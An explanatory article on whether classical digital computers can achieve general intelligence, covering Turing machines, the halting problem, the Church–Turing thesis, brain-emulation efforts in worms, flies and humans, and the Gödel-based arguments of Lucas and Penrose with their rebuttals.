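# Whether classical digital computers can have general intelligence, and what the answer would change for AI risk

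## What the question asks and the terms it needs

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means a machine's ability to match humans across the whole range of cognitive tasks. Almost everyone who tries to build it uses classical digital computers, which manipulate discrete symbols step by step without using quantum effects as a computing resource. Some philosophers, physicists and biologists think this must fail because, in their view, human intelligence depends on something such a machine cannot do or contain. They disagree about what that something is. The physicist Roger Penrose has argued since the late 1980s that no algorithm can match mathematical insight. Jobst Landgrebe and the philosopher Barry Smith think the obstacle is the chaotic coupling between brain, body and environment. Others think human intelligence depends on living tissue or on the brain's electromagnetic field.

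The question matters for AI risk because much of the worry about advanced AI concerns systems that equal or surpass people at planning, research and persuasion. If no digital computer can be generally intelligent, AGI will never arrive on this hardware, and the worry seems unfounded. How much of the worry would go away depends on which argument succeeds and exactly what it rules out. Several of the best-known arguments are about whether a machine could feel anything, which is a separate question from whether it could do these tasks.

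### Turing machines and computable functions

The graphics processors and similar chips that train and run today's large AI models are classical digital computers. (Analog AI chips, which calculate with continuous physical quantities, also exist.) The transistors in a digital chip rely on quantum physics, but the chip calculates with 0s and 1s by treating each voltage as one or the other. A large language model's outputs come from adding and multiplying numbers with finitely many digits, even though the model, with its billions of adjustable numbers, does not look much like a list of rules.

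In 1936, before electronic computers existed, the British mathematician Alan Turing described an imaginary machine with a paper tape and a scanner, which became the standard mathematical model of step-by-step computation. Each square of the tape is blank or holds one symbol from a finite set, and the scanner is always in one of a finite number of internal states. A finite table specifies what the machine does for each combination of state and scanned square. The machine either halts or writes or erases a symbol, moves one square left or right, and enters a new state. The tape never runs out and there is no time limit. Turing also showed that one such machine, the universal machine, can carry out the computation of any other, because its tape can hold the other machine's table as a program. An ordinary computer is close to a universal machine with a finite tape.

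A function here is a pairing of inputs with outputs, such as each whole number with its square. It is *computable* if some Turing machine gives the right output for every input, however slowly. It is *tractable* if a machine can do so with an amount of time and memory that is feasible in practice.

A counting argument shows that most functions on the whole numbers are not computable. Programs are finite strings of symbols, so they can all be put in a numbered list. Georg Cantor proved in 1874 that no such list can contain all the real numbers, and the same reasoning applies to functions on the whole numbers. There are therefore more functions than programs. But the counting argument does not identify any particular task that a computer cannot do.

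### The halting problem

The usual example is deciding, for any program and any input, whether the program will stop or run forever. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997, revised 2023) traces the problem to the logician Martin Davis in the early 1950s, though people often credit it to Turing. For some years the result circulated mostly by word of mouth among programmers. In *An impossible program*, the computer scientist Strachey (1965) recalled that Turing had given him a proof verbally in a railway carriage in 1953.

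The proof is short. Suppose someone has written a program H that does the job. H takes the text of any program and any input for it, always finishes, and always answers correctly, either "stops" or "runs forever". Now use H to build another program, D:

1. D takes the text of a program p and asks H what p does when its input is p's own text.
2. If H answers "stops", D goes into an endless loop.
3. If H answers "runs forever", D stops at once.

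If D stops when run on its own text, H must have output "runs forever". If D loops, H must have output "stops". Both outputs are wrong, so H does not exist.

The blogger egdaylight recounts that several readers disputed the version Strachey printed, but the theorem is not in doubt. In *A Mechanical Proof of the Unsolvability of the Halting Problem*, Boyer and Moore (1982) led a computer program to a proof of it by suggesting definitions and intermediate lemmas for the program to check.

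The theorem rules out a single program that can correctly tell, for every program, whether it stops. Computers can still settle many individual cases, and nobody has shown that people can settle them all. For example, a short program could search for an even number above two that is not the sum of two primes, and stop if it finds one. Anyone who could always tell whether a program stops could use this one to settle Goldbach's conjecture, which has been open since 1742. The halting problem is therefore an example of a non-computable task, but it gives no reason to think that human minds can perform such tasks.

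### What Church and Turing claimed

Before electronic machines, a "computer" was a person employed to calculate by hand, following fixed rules. Thousands of people did this work, and Turing modelled his machine on them. Logicians call the kind of procedure they followed an *effective method*. It has a finite number of exact instructions, reaches the result in a finite number of steps, can be carried out by a person with paper and pencil, and requires no insight or ingenuity.

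The Church–Turing thesis is the claim that a Turing machine can calculate whatever a person can calculate by following such a procedure. The American logician Alonzo Church reached an equivalent claim independently, also in 1936. One reason to believe the thesis is that very different definitions of "calculable", including Church's and Turing's, turned out to cover exactly the same functions. Another is Turing's analysis of the clerk, who can recognise only finitely many symbols, see only a limited number of squares of paper at a glance, and be in only finitely many relevant states of mind. A machine can reproduce each step a person takes under those limits. Turing did not regard this as a proof, and he described the status of a closely related claim as "something between a theorem and a definition".

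The thesis implies nothing about brains. It covers a person working by rote, which by definition excludes the insight that many doubters think machines lack. It also concerns the procedures people follow, not the tissue they use to follow them. Neural activity is a physical process, and we cannot simply assume that it consists of steps a clerk could carry out.

Some well-known philosophers on both sides of the debate about machine minds have missed this. John Searle, a famous critic of the idea that running a program could amount to understanding, wrote in 1992 that Church's thesis trivially implies that a digital computer can simulate a brain. An earlier edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry quotes Paul and Patricia Churchland, who are friendlier to the idea, making a similarly sweeping claim that a standard computer with the right program and enough time and memory can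 compute any rule-governed function from inputs to outputs. Turing proved that his universal machine can do whatever any *Turing machine* can do, but not that it can do whatever any machine or organ can do.

A thought experiment shows why the gap is real. Suppose a Turing machine takes one moment over its first step, half a moment over its second, a quarter over its third, and so on. Since 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … sums to 2, it completes infinitely many steps in two moments. It writes 0 on a chosen square and then simulates another program step by step, changing the 0 to a 1 if that program halts. After two moments the square holds the correct answer, so this machine solves the halting problem. Computing functions that no Turing machine can compute is called *hypercomputation*. Nobody has built a hypercomputer, and it may be impossible to build one, but if so, the reason is physical rather than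 logical.

### The physical version of the thesis

A different claim would bear on brains. In *Quantum theory, the Church-Turing principle and the universal quantum computer*, the physicist Deutsch (1985) proposed as a principle of physics that a universal computing machine, operating by finite means, can perfectly simulate every possible finite physical system. Stephen Wolfram proposed a similar thesis that year.

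Deutsch treated the principle as empirical and compared it to the third law of thermodynamics. No single experiment could refute it, but a well-tested physical theory that contradicted it would count against it. In his view, even arithmetic is computable only because the laws of physics happen to permit devices that add and multiply.

A Turing machine cannot meet the standard as he worded it. In classical physics a system's possible states form a continuum, while the finite inputs to a Turing machine can be put in a list, so the machine cannot perfectly simulate every state. He argued that a universal quantum computer could meet the standard, although it cannot compute any function on the whole numbers that a Turing machine can't. Later writers usually relax the standard, and the physical Church–Turing thesis is now the claim that a computer can simulate any physical process to any desired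 accuracy.

If that is true, and the brain is a finite physical system, then some program can reproduce what a brain does to any desired accuracy. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, whether it is true remains an open question. Even if it is, that doesn't settle how long the simulation would take. A separate conjecture, the extended Church–Turing thesis, addresses computing time. On one version, if any device solves a problem in time T(n) for an input of size n, a Turing machine can solve it in time T(n)^k for some fixed power k. Quantum computers may turn out to be a counterexample. So a person can accept that a program for the brain exists and still doubt that it could be run in a practical amount of time.

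### Performance, experience and method

AGI is defined by performance. A system that proves theorems, runs companies and comforts the bereaved as well as people do counts as AGI, whatever goes on inside it. Consciousness is subjective experience, meaning there is something it is like to be the system. The two may go together in practice. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues, 2026), a report by researchers at Google DeepMind and several universities, suggests that the features that theories of consciousness treat as indicators overlap closely with those that general intelligence needs. It still describes consciousness and general intelligence as independent in principle, and calls the claim of overlap speculative and contested.

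Copying a brain also differs from doing the same tasks by other means. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence* (Campero, Shiller and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the general point with two ways of sorting a list. Bubble sort goes through the list repeatedly, swapping neighbours that are out of order. Merge sort splits the list in half, sorts each half in the same way and merges the results. Both produce the same output for every list, so they compute the same function by different algorithms. But on a million items, bubble sort can need about 500 billion comparisons, while merge sort needs about 20 million.

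A brain emulation is a computer model that copies a particular brain in enough detail to reproduce its behaviour. Language models and chess programs do not attempt this. An argument that nobody will ever emulate a brain may therefore be sound and still leave open whether a quite different program could match what people do. Conversely, a program that matched a person's outputs might share none of the person's inner workings, and on some theories experience depends on those workings.

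### Four ways to answer no

Using these terms, we can split the claim that digital computers cannot have general intelligence, or cannot have everything that accompanies it in humans, into four claims of very different strength.

*Non-computability* is the claim that human minds do something for which no algorithm exists, so no program could do it in any amount of time. John Lucas and Roger Penrose, for example, argued from Gödel's incompleteness theorem that people can recognise truths that a given formal system cannot prove.

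*Intractability* is the claim that an algorithm exists but would take too much computation to run or to find. The truth-table test in logic is an example. It checks whether a formula with n variables is true under every assignment of true and false by going through 2^n rows. For 300 variables, that is about 2 × 10^90 rows, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Someone who gives this answer thinks that running a human-like mind, or learning one from data, is intractable in the same way.

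The third answer, the *unobtainable model*, is that a suitable program may exist mathematically, but nobody could write it and no training process could produce it. Landgrebe and Smith take a position of this kind when they argue that no one can capture the behaviour of organisms and minds in a mathematical model good enough to run.

*Consciousness only* is the claim that a machine could match human performance without having any experience. Integrated information theory, for example, measures consciousness by a quantity, Φ, that depends on how a system's physical parts act on one another. A network in which signals never loop back has Φ = 0, but Campero and colleagues point out that such a network can implement any function from inputs to outputs. On this theory, a system could therefore behave exactly as a conscious being does and have no experience.

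A lookup table shows the difference between non-computability, intractability and the unobtainable model, which people often confuse. Suppose the table pairs every possible conversation of up to 1,000 characters, in an alphabet of 30 symbols, with the reply a sensible person would give. It has about 10^1,477 entries, which is a finite number, so a Turing machine's tape could hold the whole table and the function is computable. But no physical memory could store the table, and nobody could fill it in. The same reasoning covers anything a person says or does in a finite life, as long as the inputs and outputs are recorded to finite precision. A defender of non-computability therefore has to argue from an *unlimited* ability, one that no finite record of behaviour could display. Defenders of the other two answers avoid this difficulty because they can grant that the program exists.

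### How the answers relate to objections to digital consciousness

Campero and colleagues sort 14 objections to the idea that a digital system could be conscious, and their scheme is useful here even though their subject is consciousness and not intelligence. They grade each objection twice. The first grade is a level, after the neuroscientist David Marr. Level 1 concerns which outputs a system gives for which inputs, Level 2 the algorithm by which it gets from one to the other, and Level 3 its physical structure and material. (Chandaria and colleagues have since extended Marr's three levels to five, with separate places for a system's causal structure, the organism and the organism's dealings with its environment.)

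The second grade measures an objection's force. A Degree 1 objection challenges computational functionalism, the view that computational organisation determines whether a system is conscious, without ruling out that digital systems are conscious. A Degree 2 objection is that there are serious practical obstacles to giving a digital system the right structure, and a Degree 3 objection is that doing so is impossible. Six of the 14 objections are Degree 3.

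| Answer | Nearest place in the scheme | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Non-computability | Level 1, Degree 3 | The argument from Gödel's theorem |
| Intractability | Level 1, Degree 2 | Consciousness as a computation whose cost grows faster than exponentially |
| Unobtainable model | No place of its own; closest to Level 2, Degree 2 | The inference that every digital approach will share the limits of today's |
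| Consciousness only | Levels 2 and 3, at any degree | Integrated information theory (Level 3, Degree 3) |

Landgrebe and Smith's argument that an adequate model is unobtainable fits the taxonomy only loosely. Campero and colleagues classify it under non-computability, on the ground that digital machines can at best approximate the equations of a chaotic system. But approximating known equations badly is a different problem from having no adequate equations to begin with. Much the same material about continuous dynamics also appears at Level 2, as an argument that consciousness needs analog processing. Campero and colleagues accept that an argument's placement can vary with how one reads it, and they advise people to state the level and degree they have in mind.

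For general intelligence, an objection's level matters more than its degree, because a machine that gives the right outputs passes the test whatever its algorithm or material. Only Level 1 objections are directly about those outputs, and only three of the 14 objections are at Level 1. A Level 2 or 3 objection could still bear on performance if the brain's method or chemistry were the only practical way to get the right outputs. The philosopher Rosa Cao's argument that the brain's functions are closely tied to its materials can be read this way. Such an argument needs a further premise about the resources other methods would require or whether anyone could find them, and with that premise it becomes a version of the intractability objection or the unobtainable-model objection.

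## The argument that a computer could do whatever a brain does

The main reason to expect general intelligence from a digital computer is that brains have it, and brains seem to be physical systems like any other. If a computer can simulate a brain closely enough, it should be able to do what the brain does. In steps:

1. The brain is a physical system. What a person says and does follows from physical laws acting on the brain's parts and on the signals that reach it from the body and the world.
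2. A digital computer can simulate the relevant physics to any accuracy we want.
3. An accurate enough simulation, receiving the same kinds of signals, would respond as a brain does.
4. Anything that responds as a human brain does, across the whole range of cognitive tasks, has general intelligence.
5. So some computer program has general intelligence.

Step 4 is true by definition, because AGI is a matter of performance. Step 2 is weaker than the physical Church–Turing thesis, which covers every physical process there is. A person could doubt that a computer can simulate the inside of a black hole and still accept the claim for brain tissue. Step 3 also asks for less than it seems to. The simulation doesn't have to predict which word a particular person will say next. It only has to say the sort of thing that person might have said, and the same person might have answered differently after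 a bad night's sleep. (Some critics think chaotic dynamics would spoil even this.)

The conclusion is only that such a program exists. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher Chalmers (2010) defends a more ambitious version that he calls the emulation argument. Its premises are that the human brain is a machine, that we will be able to emulate this machine before long, and that if we emulate it, there will be AI of at least human level. He uses "machine" to mean a complex system of law-governed parts that interact in law-governed ways, as every organ of the body appears to be, and "before long" to mean within centuries, barring obstacles such as a nuclear war or a decision to stop. He supports the second premise partly with the claim in step 2 and partly by pointing out that science keeps getting better at understanding and simulating biological machinery. Someone could accept all five steps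 above and still reject that premise because they think nobody will ever obtain an adequate model of a brain.

### Which step the critics reject

Someone who rejects step 1 because they think consciousness is non-physical must also hold that the non-physical part affects the brain in a way no machine could copy. Chalmers, who is sympathetic to some forms of dualism, sees little evidence for this form, but he doesn't consider the matter entirely settled.

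Penrose accepts that the brain is physical but denies that its physics is computable. Lucas and the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus also argued that human thought goes beyond what computing machines do. Chalmers replies to all three that his own argument doesn't require an AI to be a classical computer, or any kind of computer. If brains rely on non-algorithmic quantum processes, engineers could in principle build artificial devices that rely on them too.

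This is a reasonable defence of artificial intelligence in general, but it does not defend digital computers, since a device of that kind would not be a digital computer. The answer works better against Dreyfus. He thought the brain might work below the level of symbols and explicit rules, for example through large networks of simple connected units, but digital chips routinely run such networks.

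John Searle and Ned Block raise a different objection, that even a perfect emulation of a brain might lack a mind, or real intelligence. Chalmers disagrees with them, but he sets the dispute aside in his argument by measuring intelligence only by behaviour. A system that produces superintelligent outputs will transform the world whether or not it understands anything.

### The lookup table

The lookup table leads to a similar conclusion without any premise about physics. In 1950 Turing proposed judging a machine by whether a person exchanging typed messages with it could tell it from a human. Any such conversation has to end, so a finite table could hold a sensible reply for every stage of every possible conversation. With 100 different symbols and a limit of 10,000 characters (around 1,700 English words), the table would have at most about 10^20,000 entries. Nobody could build it, but it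 exists as a mathematical object.

This argument doesn't depend on how the brain arrives at its replies. Even if Penrose is right that mathematicians' brains use a process no algorithm can reproduce, everything they could type in 10,000 characters would still fit in the table. A dualist who rejects step 1 also has to accept that the table exists.

This doesn't fully answer the objection from non-computability, because the halting problem has finite tables too. One of them lists the right answer for every program of up to 10,000 characters, but no single program gives the right answers for all lengths. As the length limit rises, the shortest program that gives all the right answers has to keep growing, without end. Someone might think human understanding is like that, a compact, open-ended skill that programs can match only by getting longer and longer.

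But people live for a limited time, so the growth would eventually stop. The remaining disagreement is about tractability, meaning how long the program has to be and how much time it needs. The table doesn't help settle this, because it is nearly the most wasteful program anyone could devise.

The brain itself is better evidence. It has about 86 billion neurons, which signal to one another through junctions called synapses. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) estimates that it has between 100 and 1,000 trillion synapses. Even at a generous thousand bytes per synapse, describing them all would take at most 10^18 bytes, which is an enormous file but one that people could store. If a description at roughly this level is enough to reproduce what a brain does, then a program of manageable size can do it, and the argument from physics is much stronger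 than the argument from the table.

### How much computing a brain would take

Whether a description at this level is enough depends on how much of a neuron's physics matters. The simplest model in common use, the *leaky integrate-and-fire* neuron, treats the cell as a container that slowly leaks electric charge. When the charge passes a threshold, the neuron fires and resets. Simulating one millisecond of this takes between 4 and 40 arithmetic operations. The Hodgkin–Huxley equations, which track how ions flow through the cell's membrane, take from a few hundred to well over a thousand. Modellers can also divide the neuron into compartments, each with its own voltage, but each compartment adds more operations. In a 2020 review that Zanichelli and colleagues cite on this point, Joseph Carlsmith suggests that two to five compartments are enough in many situations.

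Simulating a neuron atom by atom would take far more computation. These simulations typically cover less than a millionth of a second, whereas a neuron's ion channels often take milliseconds or longer to open and close. Zanichelli and colleagues consider it unrealistic at present to simulate even a single neuron this way for any useful length of time.

Max Schons, one of the report's co-authors, estimates in *Building Brains on a Computer* that a fairly simple model would need one to ten million operations per second for each neuron. For the brain's 86 billion neurons, this comes to between about 10^17 and 10^18 per second. Zanichelli and colleagues expect that a biophysically detailed model of a whole human brain would need an exascale computer, which performs at least 10^18 operations per second, to run in real time. Supercomputers have already reached that speed.

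In simulating a brain, moving data is a bigger problem than arithmetic. Schons estimates that a simulation of a human brain using the simplest model neurons would occupy about 20,000 graphics processors and still run slowly, with the processors spending most of their time reading and writing memory.

All these figures depend on the assumption that a few equations can stand in for a neuron's molecules. If they can, simulating a brain would take a lot of computing but be feasible. If the behaviour of individual molecules matters in ways that no shorter description captures, step 2 could be true but of no practical use. Zanichelli and colleagues treat the necessary level of detail as an open empirical question. The figures also apply only to imitating neurons. A program that does the same tasks by other means might need much less computing, or much more.

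### The worm

The natural way to test steps 2 and 3 is with an animal that has very few neurons. The roundworm *C. elegans* has 302. Biologists published a wiring diagram in 1986, but forty years later nobody has a simulation that does everything the worm does. Schons notes that critics of brain emulation often bring this up.

OpenWorm, a volunteer project that began around 2011, simulates the worm at several levels, from ion channels to muscles. The simulated worm can crawl in a basic way. In the version that Zanichelli and colleagues describe, its neurons send signals to the body but receive none back, so it crawls without sensing anything.

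BAAIWorm, from 2024, closes this loop. It models 136 of the worm's neurons in detail, with 14 types of ion channel, and connects them to a body with 96 muscles in a simulated fluid. The model worm zigzags towards an attractive chemical much as a real one does. Its forward movement suffered when its makers removed the synapses or the neurons' fine branches, which suggests that the modelled nervous system helped produce the movement. But zigzagging is all it does, whereas real worms also sleep, search for food systematically and learn which smells go with food or harm.

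These projects lack measurements, not computing power, since an ordinary home computer can simulate a worm. A wiring diagram shows which neurons connect, but not how strongly, or in what way, each one affects the next. BAAIWorm's makers had electrical recordings from only five representative neurons to check their models against, and they set the synapses' properties by searching for values that reproduced the overall activity seen in real worms.

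The best recordings cover about half of the worm's neurons at once, for minutes at a time, partly because the worm's moving head is hard to keep under a microscope. Many signals also travel outside the wiring. When researchers stimulated neurons in the worm's head one at a time and measured the response across more than 23,000 pairs of neurons, activity often spread differently than expected from the anatomy. The worm's genome encodes over 300 neuropeptides, small signalling molecules that can act on cells with no direct connection to the cell that released them. Zanichelli and colleagues found no simulation that includes these molecules.

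This seems to be weak evidence against computability, because nobody has had the measurements needed to simulate the full physics of a worm and see whether the simulation goes wrong. It is somewhat better evidence that adequate models of organisms are unobtainable, although the obstacles so far look like particular measurement problems that better instruments might solve. The worm doesn't confirm step 2 either, since no one has yet reproduced the full behaviour of any animal by simulating its nervous system.

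### The fly

Fruit flies have given better results. An adult fly's brain has roughly 140,000 neurons, and in 2024 researchers published a complete *connectome*, a map of which neurons connect to which. That year Philip Shiu, another co-author of the 2025 report, and his colleagues used it to build a working model of more than 127,000 integrate-and-fire neurons.

The connectome determined nearly everything in the model. The team used earlier predictions of each neuron's transmitter chemical to decide whether that neuron should excite or inhibit its neighbours. They then adjusted a single number, the overall strength of a synapse, until stimulating the sugar-sensing neurons had the right effect on a neuron that extends the fly's mouthparts.

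They used the model to predict which neurons take part in feeding and in cleaning the antennae. They then compared its predictions with recordings from real flies and with the effects of silencing or activating particular neurons. Of 164 predictions, 91% were correct. This is impressive for such crude simulated neurons, and it suggests that models of some behaviours can leave out much of the biological detail.

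The model also leaves out a lot that probably matters elsewhere. Its neurons are silent unless stimulated, and it has no direct electrical connections between cells. It doesn't learn, and nothing in it corresponds to hunger or arousal.

In March 2026 the San Francisco company Eon Systems attached this model to a simulated body and released a video. The virtual fly follows taste cues towards food, stops to clean dust off its antennae, and eats. The Decoder covered the announcement in *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*.

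The technical account from Eon Systems, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), is more modest. The simulation uses a handful of the over 1,000 neurons that carry commands down from a fly's brain. Their activity sets things like speed and direction, while separate controllers, trained to imitate real flies, move the legs. The team chose by hand how strongly each neuron should affect the body. Visual signals enter the brain model but barely influence what the simulated fly does. The company warns against treating the result as proof that wiring alone can produce a fly's whole range of behaviour.

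In *The digital sphinx*, Brunton, Abe and colleagues (2026) showed how little one can conclude from realistic movement. They gave a simulated fly body the nervous system of the worm. They randomly connected 148 sensors on the body to the worm's 82 sensory neurons, and the signals spread through the worm's connectome. An artificial neural network then learned by trial and error to turn the activity of the worm's motor neurons into leg movements like those of real flies.

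The result walks like a fly, although worms have no legs. All the learning took place in the added network. Brunton and colleagues think a randomly connected network could have replaced the worm's connectome, though the paper doesn't report trying one.

The neuroscientist Srinivas Turaga raises the same doubt about Eon's fly in The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*. Shiu, Eon's head of engineering, concedes in the article that the company's fly is not a full copy of a real one. The doubt is much less serious for his team's 2024 brain model, because that model made predictions about individual neurons, which researchers could check in living animals.

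### Simulations the size of a human brain

Researchers have also run simulations with as many neurons as a human brain. In 2021 a Japanese group used a supercomputer to simulate the 68 billion neurons of a cerebellum, the region at the back of the brain that contains most of its neurons. The simulation ran 578 times slower than real time. A group at Fudan University in China later simulated all 86 billion neurons of a whole brain on about 14,000 graphics processors, and this ran 65 to 119 times slower than real time.

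The Chinese model reproduced some of the patterns in brain scans of a person looking at pictures, and its activity predicted people's emotional ratings of the images moderately well (a correlation of about 0.66). But the team had tuned the model to match brain scans. They also had to infer the wiring from scans far too coarse to show individual cells, and according to Schons, the model has five to ten times fewer synapses per neuron than a real brain. The model can't hold a conversation or solve a problem. It shows that hardware can simulate roughly this many simple neurons, but not whether such neurons would think if they were connected correctly.

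An accurate map of the human brain's connections is a long way off. The largest piece of human brain imaged in enough detail to see synapses is about a cubic millimetre, or 0.00007% of the whole. The first release of that data included only 104 neurons that people had checked for errors. Zanichelli and colleagues expect that it will never be possible to record every neuron in a living human brain. Modellers would therefore have to work out what each neuron does from its structure and chemistry, which nobody can yet do reliably.

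### Programs that copy no brain

If nobody ever emulates a human brain, Chalmers's emulation argument would fail. Digital computers might still have general intelligence, though, because AGI requires only some program that performs as well as people do.

Zanichelli and colleagues give the example of a language model trained on someone's diary. It could learn to write in that person's style and express their opinions. If asked about a childhood event that the diary never mentions, it would probably make something up, because it has no access to the memories in the writer's brain. So it fails as a copy of the person. But AGI doesn't require anyone's childhood memories, and a system without them could still be an excellent engineer.

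The worm-brained fly slightly supports this point. It is worthless as a model of either animal, but training still got it to walk with the wrong nervous system. Walking is a long way from general intelligence, though, and the training relied on imitating recordings of real flies.

Chalmers lists several routes to AI besides emulation. Programmers could write it directly, which he doubts will work. They could evolve programs through variation and selection, or build a system that learns from experience, as today's language models do. He also argues, without relying on emulation, that since evolution produced human-level intelligence without foresight, people, who have foresight, should be able to produce it too, and faster.

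One can object that evolution needed an immensely long history or extraordinary luck. Evolution also worked in living tissue, so applying the argument to digital computers requires the further premise that whatever evolution produced in tissue has a counterpart in software.

Schons compares language models to aeroplanes, which fly with jet engines and metal frames rather than feathers. We know there is more than one way to fly because we have seen aeroplanes do it. A successful brain emulation would show that a digital computer can have general intelligence. Without one, people who expect AGI from digital computers have to point to what other kinds of program can do, and people who think it is impossible need a reason that applies to every program, including those that work nothing like a brain.

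## The argument from Gödel's theorem that minds exceed algorithms

The best-known attempt to find a limit that applies to every program comes from mathematical logic. In 1931 Kurt Gödel proved that any consistent set of axioms and rules for arithmetic leaves some truths about whole numbers unproved. A computer follows rules, so any computer that proves theorems seems unable to prove some of these truths. Yet a mathematician who understands Gödel's proof seems able to recognise one of the truths the computer misses. Lucas and Penrose concluded that no computer can reproduce the human mind. Most logicians think the argument fails, including some who agree with its conclusion.

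### Gödel's two theorems

A *formal system* consists of a precise language, a set of axioms, and rules for deriving new statements from old ones. The rules must be exact enough that a computer could check any proposed proof. The standard example is Peano Arithmetic, whose axioms cover zero, adding one, addition, multiplication and proof by induction. A system is *consistent* if it never proves both a statement and its opposite. It is *sound* if everything it proves is true, which is a stronger requirement.

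For this argument, formal systems and Turing machines are interchangeable. A program can list all the theorems of a system by checking every possible proof in turn. Conversely, for any program that prints arithmetical statements, there is a formal system that proves those statements and whatever follows from them.

Gödel's first incompleteness theorem is that any consistent formal system with a modest amount of arithmetic has some statement it can neither prove nor disprove. (This slightly stronger version is due to the logician Barkley Rosser.) The second theorem is that no such system can prove its own consistency.

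To prove the first theorem for a system F, Gödel built a statement G(F), which logicians call the Gödel sentence of F. The construction goes like this:

1. Give every formula a number. If the symbol 0 has code 1 and the symbol = has code 2, for example, the formula 0 = 0 becomes 2^1 × 3^2 × 5^1 = 90. Anyone can recover the formula by factorising the number. Proofs get numbers in a similar way.
2. Checking a proof is now a calculation. So there is an arithmetical formula Proof(x, y) that is true exactly when y is the number of a proof in F of formula number x. "For every y, not Proof(x, y)" then means that F does not prove formula number x.
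3. Some formulas contain a variable, as "x is even" does. Take formula number n, put the number n itself in place of its variable, and let diag(n) be the number of the resulting formula.
4. The formula "F does not prove formula number diag(x)" has a number too. Call it u, and put u in place of x. The result is G(F): "F does not prove formula number diag(u)".

By the definition in step 3, diag(u) is the number of the formula we get by putting u into formula number u. That formula is G(F), so G(F) is true exactly when F does not prove it.

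Suppose F did prove G(F). Some number y would then encode the proof. Since F can carry out any finite calculation, F would also prove that y encodes a proof of G(F). That contradicts G(F), so F would be inconsistent. Therefore, if F is consistent, it does not prove G(F), which makes G(F) true.

Krajewski (2020) points out in *On the Anti-Mechanist Arguments Based on Gödel's Theorem* that G(F) is equivalent to the statement that a certain equation has no whole-number solutions, so there is nothing mystical about its truth.

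The second theorem follows quickly. The reasoning two paragraphs back is elementary enough to formalize in F, so F proves "if F is consistent, then G(F)". If F also proved its own consistency, it would prove G(F), and we have just seen that a consistent F does not.

A stronger system can often prove what a weaker one cannot. In *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, I*, Koellner (2018) describes a sequence of systems that starts with Peano Arithmetic. Each system proves the consistency of the one before it but not its own.

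### Lucas's argument and Penrose's first version

Lucas gave his argument as a talk in Oxford in 1959 and published it in 1961 as *Minds, Machines and Gödel*. The idea was already in the air. According to Krajewski, the logician Emil Post had written down a version in 1941 and then rejected it, concluding only that people cannot *construct* a machine that does all the thinking they can. Lucas had no such doubts. His argument runs:

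1. Any machine that someone proposes as a model of a mind corresponds to a formal system F, whose theorems are the arithmetical statements that the machine produces as true.
2. If the machine is an adequate model, F is consistent and includes ordinary arithmetic.
3. So F does not prove G(F), and the machine never produces G(F) as true.
4. A person who follows Gödel's proof can see that G(F) is true.
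5. So the person can do something the machine cannot, and the machine is not an adequate model of that person's mind.

Adding G(F) to the machine's axioms produces a different machine with a different Gödel sentence, and Lucas can repeat his reasoning. He regards the argument as a method for refuting each proposed machine in turn. In *The Gödelian Argument*, Lucas (2003) insists that he never claimed to be better than all computers, only to differ from each particular one.

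Penrose put forward his first version in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and refined it in *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). It uses the halting problem, and it is about the whole community of mathematicians, not one person:

1. Suppose mathematicians use some algorithm A to establish that programs run forever. Given a program and an input, A halts exactly when mathematicians can establish that the program never stops on that input.
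2. A is sound, so it never halts when the program would in fact stop.
3. Let K be the program that takes the text of any program p and runs A on p, with p's own text as the input. If A halted when given K and K's own text, K would halt on its own text too, and A would have made a mistake. So A doesn't halt in this case, and K runs forever on its own text.
4. Anyone who knows that A is sound can follow step 3, and so knows that K runs forever.
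5. A never establishes this. So A does not capture everything that mathematicians can establish.

Penrose's critics mostly accept his conclusion that mathematicians do not use a "knowably sound" algorithm to find out what is true. But mathematicians might be following a sound algorithm without being able to know that it is sound, and Penrose needs further arguments to rule this out.

### Knowing that F is consistent

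Gödel's theorem establishes only the conditional "if F is consistent, then G(F)", and F proves that too. To establish G(F) itself, which F can't prove, a person must know that F is consistent. The philosopher Hilary Putnam raised this objection with Lucas before the 1961 paper came out, and it is still the main one. The computer scientist Aaronson adds in *PHYS771 Lecture 10.5* that a computer that is also allowed to assume F's consistency can prove G(F) as well.

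We have good reason to believe that some systems are consistent. Lucas cites the logician Gerhard Gentzen, who proved the consistency of Peano Arithmetic using a principle from outside it. But a program with Gentzen's principle could give the same proof. For any system someone proposes as a model of him, Lucas needs to know whether it is consistent, and that is much harder.

Koellner's example is Peano Arithmetic with the Riemann hypothesis, an unsolved conjecture in number theory, added as an axiom. The hypothesis can be stated in the form "every whole number has property P", where a computer can check P for any given number. If the hypothesis is false, some number lacks P, and Peano Arithmetic can prove this by calculation, so the combined system is inconsistent. If the hypothesis is true, the combined system is consistent. Anyone who could simply see whether this system is consistent could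 therefore settle the Riemann hypothesis.

A person who could do this for every system could also solve the halting problem, which no algorithm can do. So if we assume that people have this ability, we assume what the argument was supposed to prove.

Lucas replies that the "mechanist", his name for the opponent who proposes the machine, must say whether it is consistent. If the mechanist can't vouch for its consistency, Lucas does not consider the machine a serious candidate. If he can, Lucas infers that G(F) is true.

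This only shifts the difficulty to the mechanist. Krajewski points out that no algorithm can pick out the consistent machines, so a mechanist who always vouched correctly for a machine's consistency would need a non-computable ability. If the mechanist might be wrong, then Lucas is just taking the mechanist's word and doesn't know that G(F) is true. A machine that took the mechanist's word could draw the same inference.

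Krajewski also has a more general result against Lucas. It covers any systematic method that, given a consistent machine, supplies an arithmetical statement the machine does not produce. The method need not use Gödel sentences, and its statements need not even be true. If an algorithm can carry out the method, then some machine M produces exactly the statements the method supplies. If those statements were consistent with one another, M would be a consistent machine, so the method would have to supply a statement that M does not produce. But M produces every statement the method supplies, so the statements cannot all be consistent with one another, and anyone who accepts all of them has inconsistent beliefs. Krajewski proves a similar theorem for Penrose, who undertakes to supply such statements only for sound machines. In that case, at least one of the statements must be false.

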